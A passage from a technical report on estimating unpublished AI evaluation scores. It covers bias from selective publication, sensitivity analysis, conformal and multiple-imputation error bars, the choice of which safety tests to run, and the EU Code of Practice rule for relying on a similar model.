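In the third row, publication does not depend on the score, yet this explanation fits the published data as well as the true one in the second row. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues proved in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* that for any MNAR model, there is an MAR model that fits the observed data equally well but generally makes different predictions for the missing values. Choosing between the two requires outside information, such as an instrument, knowledge of how developers decide what to publish, or some of the missing scores.

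### Sensitivity analysis

Without that information, an analyst can still work out how strong the selection would have to be to change a conclusion. The usual method is to predict the missing scores as if they were MAR, lower every prediction by $\delta$ points, and find the $\delta$ at which the conclusion changes. For a dangerous-capability evaluation, where high scores are the worrying ones, the analyst raises the predictions instead.

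In the example, 40% of the scores are missing, so the estimated mean is $82.5 - 0.4\delta$. The conclusion that the models average at least 80 fails once $\delta$ exceeds 6.25 points, and the true $\delta$ is 18.75. The same method works for a single model. If its predicted score is 85 and the requirement is 75, the conclusion changes at a $\delta$ of 10.

Analysts may find it easier to judge how much more often developers publish good results than bad ones. If a 90 is $k$ times as likely to be published as a 60, the estimated mean in the example is

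$$60 + \frac{90}{3+k}$$

The mean is 82.5 with equal chances and 75 with the true ratio of 3. It falls below 80 when $k$ exceeds 1.5, so someone who believes that developers publish good safety results at least twice as often as bad ones should not accept the claim that the average is 80.

For tests of rare failures, shifting the logit makes more sense than shifting the percentage. Adding 0.69 to the logit doubles the odds of failure.

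The right $\delta$ also depends on the reason for the gap. An analyst could use zero if testers chose the models by lottery, and a large value if a developer is known to have run the test and kept the result private. If nothing is known about the 40 missing scores, each could be anywhere from 0 to 100, which puts the mean between 49.5 and 89.5. A range that wide supports few decisions, but the published scores alone are not enough to narrow it.

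### Running a random sample of the missing evaluations

Evaluators could measure $\delta$ directly by running a random sample of the missing cells. Suppose they do this for 10 of the 40 unpublished models in the example. The average score of those 10 should be about 63.75, with a standard error of 2.8 points. The prediction of 82.5 would be nearly seven standard errors too high, so even this small sample would reveal the error. Combining the sample with the published scores would give an estimated mean of about 75 for all 100 models, with a standard error of 1.1 points.

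The sample also provides the missing observation probabilities. If it shows that about 35 of the unpublished scores are 60s, then developers published 15 of about 50 such scores, or about 30%. Ma and Chen tested weights based on a small random sample of ratings as a comparison method. On the coat data, these weights lowered Soft-Impute's squared error from 1.064 to 1.052, a smaller reduction than with weights estimated from the pattern of gaps.

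A small sample is much better at measuring an average than at ruling out rare bad results. If evaluators run 20 randomly chosen cells and find no dangerous score, as many as 14% of the missing scores could still be dangerous, at 95% confidence.

The comparison is fair only if the new runs use the same model versions and settings as the published ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that randomness in a model's answers can move a score by 1 to 3 points between runs, and developers' own scores may be too favourable. Evaluators should also rerun a random sample of the published cells. If those scores also come out 5 points lower than reported, a 5-point drop in the missing cells is probably due to the settings, not selective publication.

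Evaluators have to choose the cells at random, because picking convenient models brings back the selection bias they are trying to measure. If a developer refuses access to a selected model, evaluators should report the refusal and try a pessimistic score for that cell, instead of substituting a model from a more willing developer.

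## Error bars, choosing which evaluations to run, and acting on a predicted score

A predicted score can help someone decide whether to run an evaluation only if they know how wrong the prediction could be. If a dangerous-capability evaluation has a threshold of 60, a prediction of 40 is reassuring when errors rarely exceed 5 points, but not when errors of 25 points are common.

### Residual variance

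The predictor based on correlations between benchmarks comes with its own error estimate. Smola gives the share of the variance in evaluation $j$ that a set $A$ of known benchmarks leaves unexplained:

$$\sigma^2_{j\mid A} = 1 - R_{jA}R_{AA}^{-1}R_{Aj}$$

Here $R_{AA}$ holds the correlations among the known benchmarks, and $R_{jA}$ holds their correlations with the missing evaluation. With one known benchmark, the formula reduces to the earlier $1 - r^2$, so when the correlation is 0.6, the error has a standard deviation of 0.8 units. This equals 12 points if the evaluation's scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. If the errors are normally distributed, a 90% interval would then extend about 20 points either side of the prediction.

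This formula doesn't use any of the new model's scores, so an analyst can compute the error bar before testing the model. For the same reason, a very unusual model gets the same error bar as an ordinary one.

The formula also treats the estimated correlations as exact. On the early BenchPress matrix, those correlations implied an $R^2$ of 0.756, or a typical error of 0.49 standard deviations. The actual $R^2$ was −0.085, which corresponds to a typical error of 1.04 standard deviations, so the error bars would have been less than half the correct width.

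### Multiple imputation

Multiple imputation, which Rubin also developed, includes the uncertainty about the factors and loadings.

1. Draw a plausible set of factors and loadings, for example from a Bayesian fit.
2. Fill every gap with the resulting prediction plus random noise.
3. Repeat this to get, say, 20 completed tables.
4. Run the intended analysis on each table and combine the answers.

For a single missing score, the spread of the 20 filled-in values is the error bar. For a summary such as the average of a safety column, the total variance is

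$$T = W + \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{m}\right)B$$

where $m$ is the number of tables, $W$ is the average squared standard error within a table, and $B$ is the variance of the estimates between tables. If $W$ is 2 and $B$ is 1, then 20 tables give a total of 3.05 and a standard error of 1.75 points. An analyst who ignored $B$ would report 1.41.

BenchPress also averages ten completed tables, but the spread among them can't replace multiple imputation. All ten fits use the same published scores with no added noise, so they differ only in their random starting points.

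Standard multiple imputation assumes that scores are missing at random. If developers withhold bad results, all 20 imputed tables are too optimistic in the same way, so the spread between them doesn't reveal the error.

### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction can give valid error bars even when the regression is wrong or its errors are not normally distributed. Suppose an analyst hides 99 known scores, predicts them and ranks the absolute errors. If the error on a new cell is equally likely to take any position among the 100, it has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest. The interval given by the new prediction plus or minus the 90th smallest of the 99 errors therefore contains the true score at least 90% of the time.

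This argument requires exchangeability, which means that the errors would be just as likely in any other order. Hiding published scores at random makes them exchangeable with each other, but not with scores that nobody published.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos used a version of this method for BenchPress's 27-point intervals. They divided each error by a risk score for its cell, took the 90th percentile of these ratios, and multiplied it by the risk score of the cell being predicted. Riskier cells therefore get wider intervals. In a separate test on 23 well-covered benchmarks, 80% intervals had a median width of 32.3 points when BenchPress was given five models' scores on the benchmark, and 23.0 points when it was given 20. Both sets of intervals contained about 80% of the hidden scores.

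The earlier example of 100 models shows how selective publication breaks the guarantee. Developers published 45 scores of 90 and 15 scores of 60, and withheld 5 scores of 90 and 35 scores of 60. The predictor gives every model 82.5, so its error is 7.5 points for a 90 and 22.5 for a 60. A conformal interval calibrated on the published scores for 70% coverage runs from 75 to 90. It contains 75% of the published scores but only 12.5% of the unpublished ones.

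Weighting can correct the interval if the analyst knows each score's chance of publication, $p$. Counting each published error $(1-p)/p$ times makes the 45 published 90s count as 5 and the 15 published 60s count as 35, which are the numbers of unpublished 90s and 60s. The 70% interval then extends 22.5 points either side of the prediction and includes the 60s. But these probabilities are as hard to estimate here as they were for correcting the predictions.

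Testing only strong models causes a similar problem, because the interval may then be far too narrow for a weak one.

Valid 90% intervals have 90% coverage on average over all cells, but coverage may be lower in any one column. If BenchPress's intervals missed all eight scores in a safety column, overall coverage would fall by only 0.3 percentage points.

### BenchPress's reliability score

The risk score used for those intervals comes from a small neural network that Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained to predict the size of BenchPress's error on each cell. Half of its 16 inputs measure how much predictions for the cell differ across other settings and methods. The other half describe the available data, such as how many scores there are for the model and the benchmark, and how closely each correlates with the best-matching other model or benchmark.

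They sorted the hidden scores by predicted risk and measured the median error on the most trusted ones.

| Share of predictions kept | Median absolute error |
|---|---|
| Most trusted 20% | 1.83 |
| Most trusted 40% | 2.51 |
| Most trusted 60% | 3.10 |
| All | 4.63 |

The score clearly helps separate good predictions from bad ones, but a prediction with a small error in points may still be uninformative. The score depends partly on how much models' results vary on the benchmark, and errors are smaller where all models perform about the same. Some of the most trusted cells may therefore belong to benchmarks where guessing the average would also have been accurate.

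Agreement between methods can also mislead, because they all learn from the same published scores. If developers withheld bad results, the methods' predictions could agree and still be far too optimistic. The network can't learn to account for this, because it has no prediction errors on unpublished scores to learn from.

### Choosing which evaluations to run

An evaluator who can afford a few evaluations on a new model has to choose which ones. Smola compares several rules for this. Four of them add one benchmark at a time, always the one that raises some objective the most. Two of the objectives reward coverage, meaning how well the chosen set predicts every benchmark:

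$$F_{\text{EV}}(A) = \sum_j \left(1 - \sigma^2_{j\mid A}\right), \qquad F_{\text{FL}}(A) = \sum_j \max_{i \in A} r^+_{ij}$$

Explained variance, $F_{\text{EV}}$, adds up the share of each benchmark's variance that the chosen set explains. Facility location, $F_{\text{FL}}$, adds up each benchmark's highest correlation with any benchmark in the set, counting negative correlations as zero ($r^+_{ij}$). Computing it requires no matrix inverse, and greedily choosing one benchmark at a time always reaches at least 63% of the best possible value.

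Engineers who place sensors often maximise entropy instead, which measures how uncertain the chosen readings are jointly. Each step then adds the benchmark that the chosen set predicts worst, which could well be an outlier that doesn't help predict any other benchmark. Another common objective, mutual information, favours benchmarks that the others predict well, even if including them adds little. Across Smola's eleven matrices, facility location was never significantly worse than either objective, and it was significantly better in about half to two thirds of the comparisons.

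Coverage suits someone who wants a good average prediction, but it can leave out a safety evaluation that is uncorrelated with the other evaluations. An example set has 20 coding benchmarks, 20 maths benchmarks and one safety evaluation. Benchmarks on the same subject have a correlation of 0.8, coding and maths benchmarks have a correlation of 0.5, and the safety evaluation is uncorrelated with all of them. The table shows how much each choice adds to explained variance.

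| Step | Best capability benchmark | Its gain | Gain from the safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A coding benchmark | 18.2 | 1 |
| 2 | A maths benchmark | 8.7 | 1 |
| 3 | A second coding benchmark | 1.5 | 1 |
| 4 | A second maths benchmark | 1.4 | 1 |
| 5 | A third coding benchmark | 0.7 | 1 |

The safety evaluation always adds exactly 1, because running it explains only its own variance. An evaluator who can run only four evaluations would therefore choose two coding and two maths benchmarks. These would explain about 72% of the variance in each of the other capability benchmarks and none in the safety evaluation. Yet the evaluator most needs to run the safety evaluation, because no other test can predict its result.

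Facility location would select the safety evaluation at step 3 here, because a second coding benchmark adds little to its objective. In a table with many separate groups of benchmarks, it would select the safety evaluation later. Maximising entropy would select the safety evaluation at step 2, but only because the other benchmarks don't predict its scores, and it would select a benchmark of pure noise for the same reason.

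A better remedy is to weight each evaluation by how much its result matters and maximise the weighted sum of explained variance. In this example, a weight of 2 moves the safety evaluation up to step 3, and a weight of 10 moves it to step 2. If a decision depends on the safety result alone, the evaluator can ignore the other columns and choose whichever evaluation most reduces the safety result's residual variance. If the safety evaluation is isolated, the evaluator has to run it directly.

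The same neglect occurs on real data. Zeng and Papailiopoulos built six lists of ten benchmarks to run, using different goals and cost limits, and none includes the safety column or CyberGym. Isolation may not be the only reason, because their error measures pool all the published scores, which gives a column with few results little influence on the choice.

In *Certifiable Evaluation*, Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues instead choose tests to guarantee narrow prediction intervals for tests that nobody has run. They prove that if scores depend on $r$ factors, fewer than $r$ tests cannot give any useful guarantee. The width of their interval is inversely proportional to the smallest singular value of the chosen tests' loadings, which is zero when the tests leave some factor unmeasured. In the earlier example with two capability seeds and a separate safety factor, that value is zero, so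 the interval is infinitely wide, a useful warning that ridge regression does not give. Adding the safety seed raises the singular value to 0.79.

Their own table of 157 models and 86 tasks had an effective rank of eight, so five tests would have been too few for a guarantee. Their selection method halved the width of the intervals compared with choosing tests at random, and the 95% intervals had coverage within 0.8 percentage points of the target. But the theory assumes that a few factors determine all scores apart from noise, so its guarantee doesn't apply to a safety evaluation that measures something outside those factors.

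### Running part of the evaluation

An evaluator with access to the model can run a random sample of the test's questions and use predictions to make the estimate more precise. *CollabEval* (Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues, 2026) does this with a table that has one column per question instead of one per evaluation. Older models have answered most of the questions, and the new model has answered a few.

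1. Choose $n$ of the test's $N$ questions at random and run the new model on them.
2. Divide these questions into groups. Hide the new model's scores on one group at a time, and fill the table with a low-rank fit.
3. Average the real scores on the sample, and correct for how easy or hard the sample seems to be.

Writing $S_j$ for a real score and $\hat Y_j$ for a predicted one, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{sample}} S_j - \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{sample}} \hat Y_j - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all}} \hat Y_j\right)$$

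Suppose a test has 1,000 harmful requests, and the new model complies with 12 of a random 100. The predicted compliance rate is 9% on those 100 and 7% on the whole test. The sample therefore seems to overstate the model's compliance rate by 2 points, so the estimate is 12% minus 2 points, or 10%. Filling in the other 900 answers with predictions would give 7.3%, because the predictions are about 3 points too low and make up most of the total.

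The corrected estimate is unbiased even when the low-rank fit is poor, because the random sample measures the fit's average error and the formula subtracts it. Bad predictions only make the estimate less precise. Scaling the predictions by how useful they are makes the method at least as precise as the plain sample average when samples are large.

The gain depends on how well the predictions identify which questions the model fails. If the sample is a small part of the test and the correlation between real and predicted scores is $\rho$, the width of the confidence interval is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. Fisch and colleagues got intervals up to 30% narrower on five text-generation benchmarks. A 30% reduction corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71 and is roughly what doubling the sample would achieve. With a correlation of 0.2, the interval would shrink by only 2%.

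The estimate becomes biased if the evaluator chooses questions based on how the model is likely to answer them. The evaluator also needs older models' answers to each question, which developers may not publish for a safety test. Rare failures are still hard to rule out, because a model that refuses all 100 sampled requests could comply with up to 3% of the full set, at 95% confidence.

### Deciding whether to test

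Suppose a regression predicts a score of 4 on a risk index, and the model must not exceed 10. If the errors are normal with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, the chance that the true score is over the limit is

$$p = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{10-4}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Let running the evaluation cost 1 and missing a breach cost 10, and assume that the evaluation would catch any breach in time to prevent the harm. Testing is worthwhile when $10p$ is more than 1.

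| Standard deviation of the error | Chance of exceeding the limit | Expected cost of skipping | Cost of testing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.7% | 0.67 | 1 | Skip |
| 12 | 31% | 3.1 | 1 | Test |

Both rows have the same predicted score, so the decision depends entirely on the error. The two choices have the same expected loss when the error's standard deviation is about 4.7.

The decision to skip is easily reversed. If a missed breach cost more than 15 times as much as the test, testing would be cheaper even with the smaller error. A real catastrophe would probably cost far more than that. Selective publication could also reverse the decision, because the chance of a breach exceeds 10% if the prediction is 0.9 points too low. An evaluator who applied this rule to 100 such models would skip every test and miss about seven breaches. That is the cheaper choice at these prices,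 but a regulator may reasonably reject it.

The calculation also depends on the probability of a large error, which the median error alone doesn't provide. Suppose BenchPress predicts a score 15 points below a danger threshold. If errors are normally distributed with the reported median size of 4.63 points, the chance of exceeding the threshold is about 1.4%. The conformal intervals imply a chance between 2.5% and 5%, if errors are equally likely in both directions. An evaluator who tests whenever the chance is above 2% would skip the test based on the first estimate and run it based on the second.

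### Rules for relying on a similar model

Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and other experts drafted the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The chapter sets detailed conditions for treating one model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with another. A developer applies this test separately to each systemic risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control.

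The older model must first qualify as a safe reference. It must either have passed the code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code was published in July 2025. The developer must also know the model well, a condition that the developer's own models meet automatically under the code. For another company's model, the developer needs all the information required for a full risk assessment, including the model's parameters.

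The new model must then meet three conditions. First, the developer must foresee no materially different way for the risk to arise. Second, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless increases. Third, there must be no known difference between the models, including in their tendencies and safeguards, that could materially increase the risk. A version of the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page specifies that the benchmarks must cover both general capabilities and capabilities specific to the risk. General benchmarks alone could miss the capabilities a model gained from extra training in cyberattacks.

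A model that qualifies doesn't need independent external evaluations for that risk, and its developer doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access after release. The developer must still run its own evaluations and justify the comparison to the EU's AI Office. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or complete the steps it skipped.

| | EU code | Imputation |
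|---|---|---|
| Scores on the new model | Lightweight benchmarks, with none materially above the reference model's | Seed scores that share factors with the missing evaluation |
| Older results | One reference model | Many models with a score on the missing evaluation |
| Behaviour | No known difference that increases the risk | A seed score or feature that varies with the behaviour |
| Uncertainty | A "sufficiently wide safety margin" | An interval calibrated on cells like the missing one |

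The code is stricter than imputation in one respect, because a model that clearly outperforms its reference cannot normally use the exemption. This rule avoids predictions for models stronger than any in the data, where regressions did worst. The exemption also depends on a direct comparison of the models' architecture and safeguards, which most score predictors ignore.

The comparison is weaker on behaviour, because benchmark scores are little guide to whether a model complies with harmful requests. It therefore relies on there being no *known* difference, and a developer that has not measured a behaviour may not know that it has changed. The rule for older models has a similar gap, because a model can serve as a reference without having been through the code's assessment. The result the developer wants to reuse may then not exist, whereas a predictor would at least need other models' scores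 on that evaluation.

The code gives no number for the safety margin. Its general rules on margins mention the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which could include the errors of earlier predictions on models that evaluators later tested. A developer could add the upper end of a conformal interval to the reference model's result and check that the total is still acceptable. This would be convincing only if the earlier cases weren't chosen because they turned out well.

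Developers also set their own triggers for new evaluations. Google, for example, has promised to run them after a material increase in performance. Under the code, developers should define trigger points based on criteria such as time, training compute or stage of development. Until a trigger occurs, the developer in effect applies the old safety result to the new version. This is reasonable for a dangerous capability that rises with general performance. But a change in refusals would not set off a performance trigger if the model's benchmark scores stayed the same.

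Using results from another company's model is even harder. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that companies' biological risk evaluations are difficult to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. If a score matrix puts such results in one column, the scores in that column are difficult to compare for the same reasons.

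Regulators can now check these comparisons. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Martino Lena objects that companies still decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose these as decisions. The same objection applies to the choice of "relevant" benchmarks. The AI Office could evaluate a random sample of the models that claimed the exemption to measure how often a similar model turned out to be less safe than its reference.
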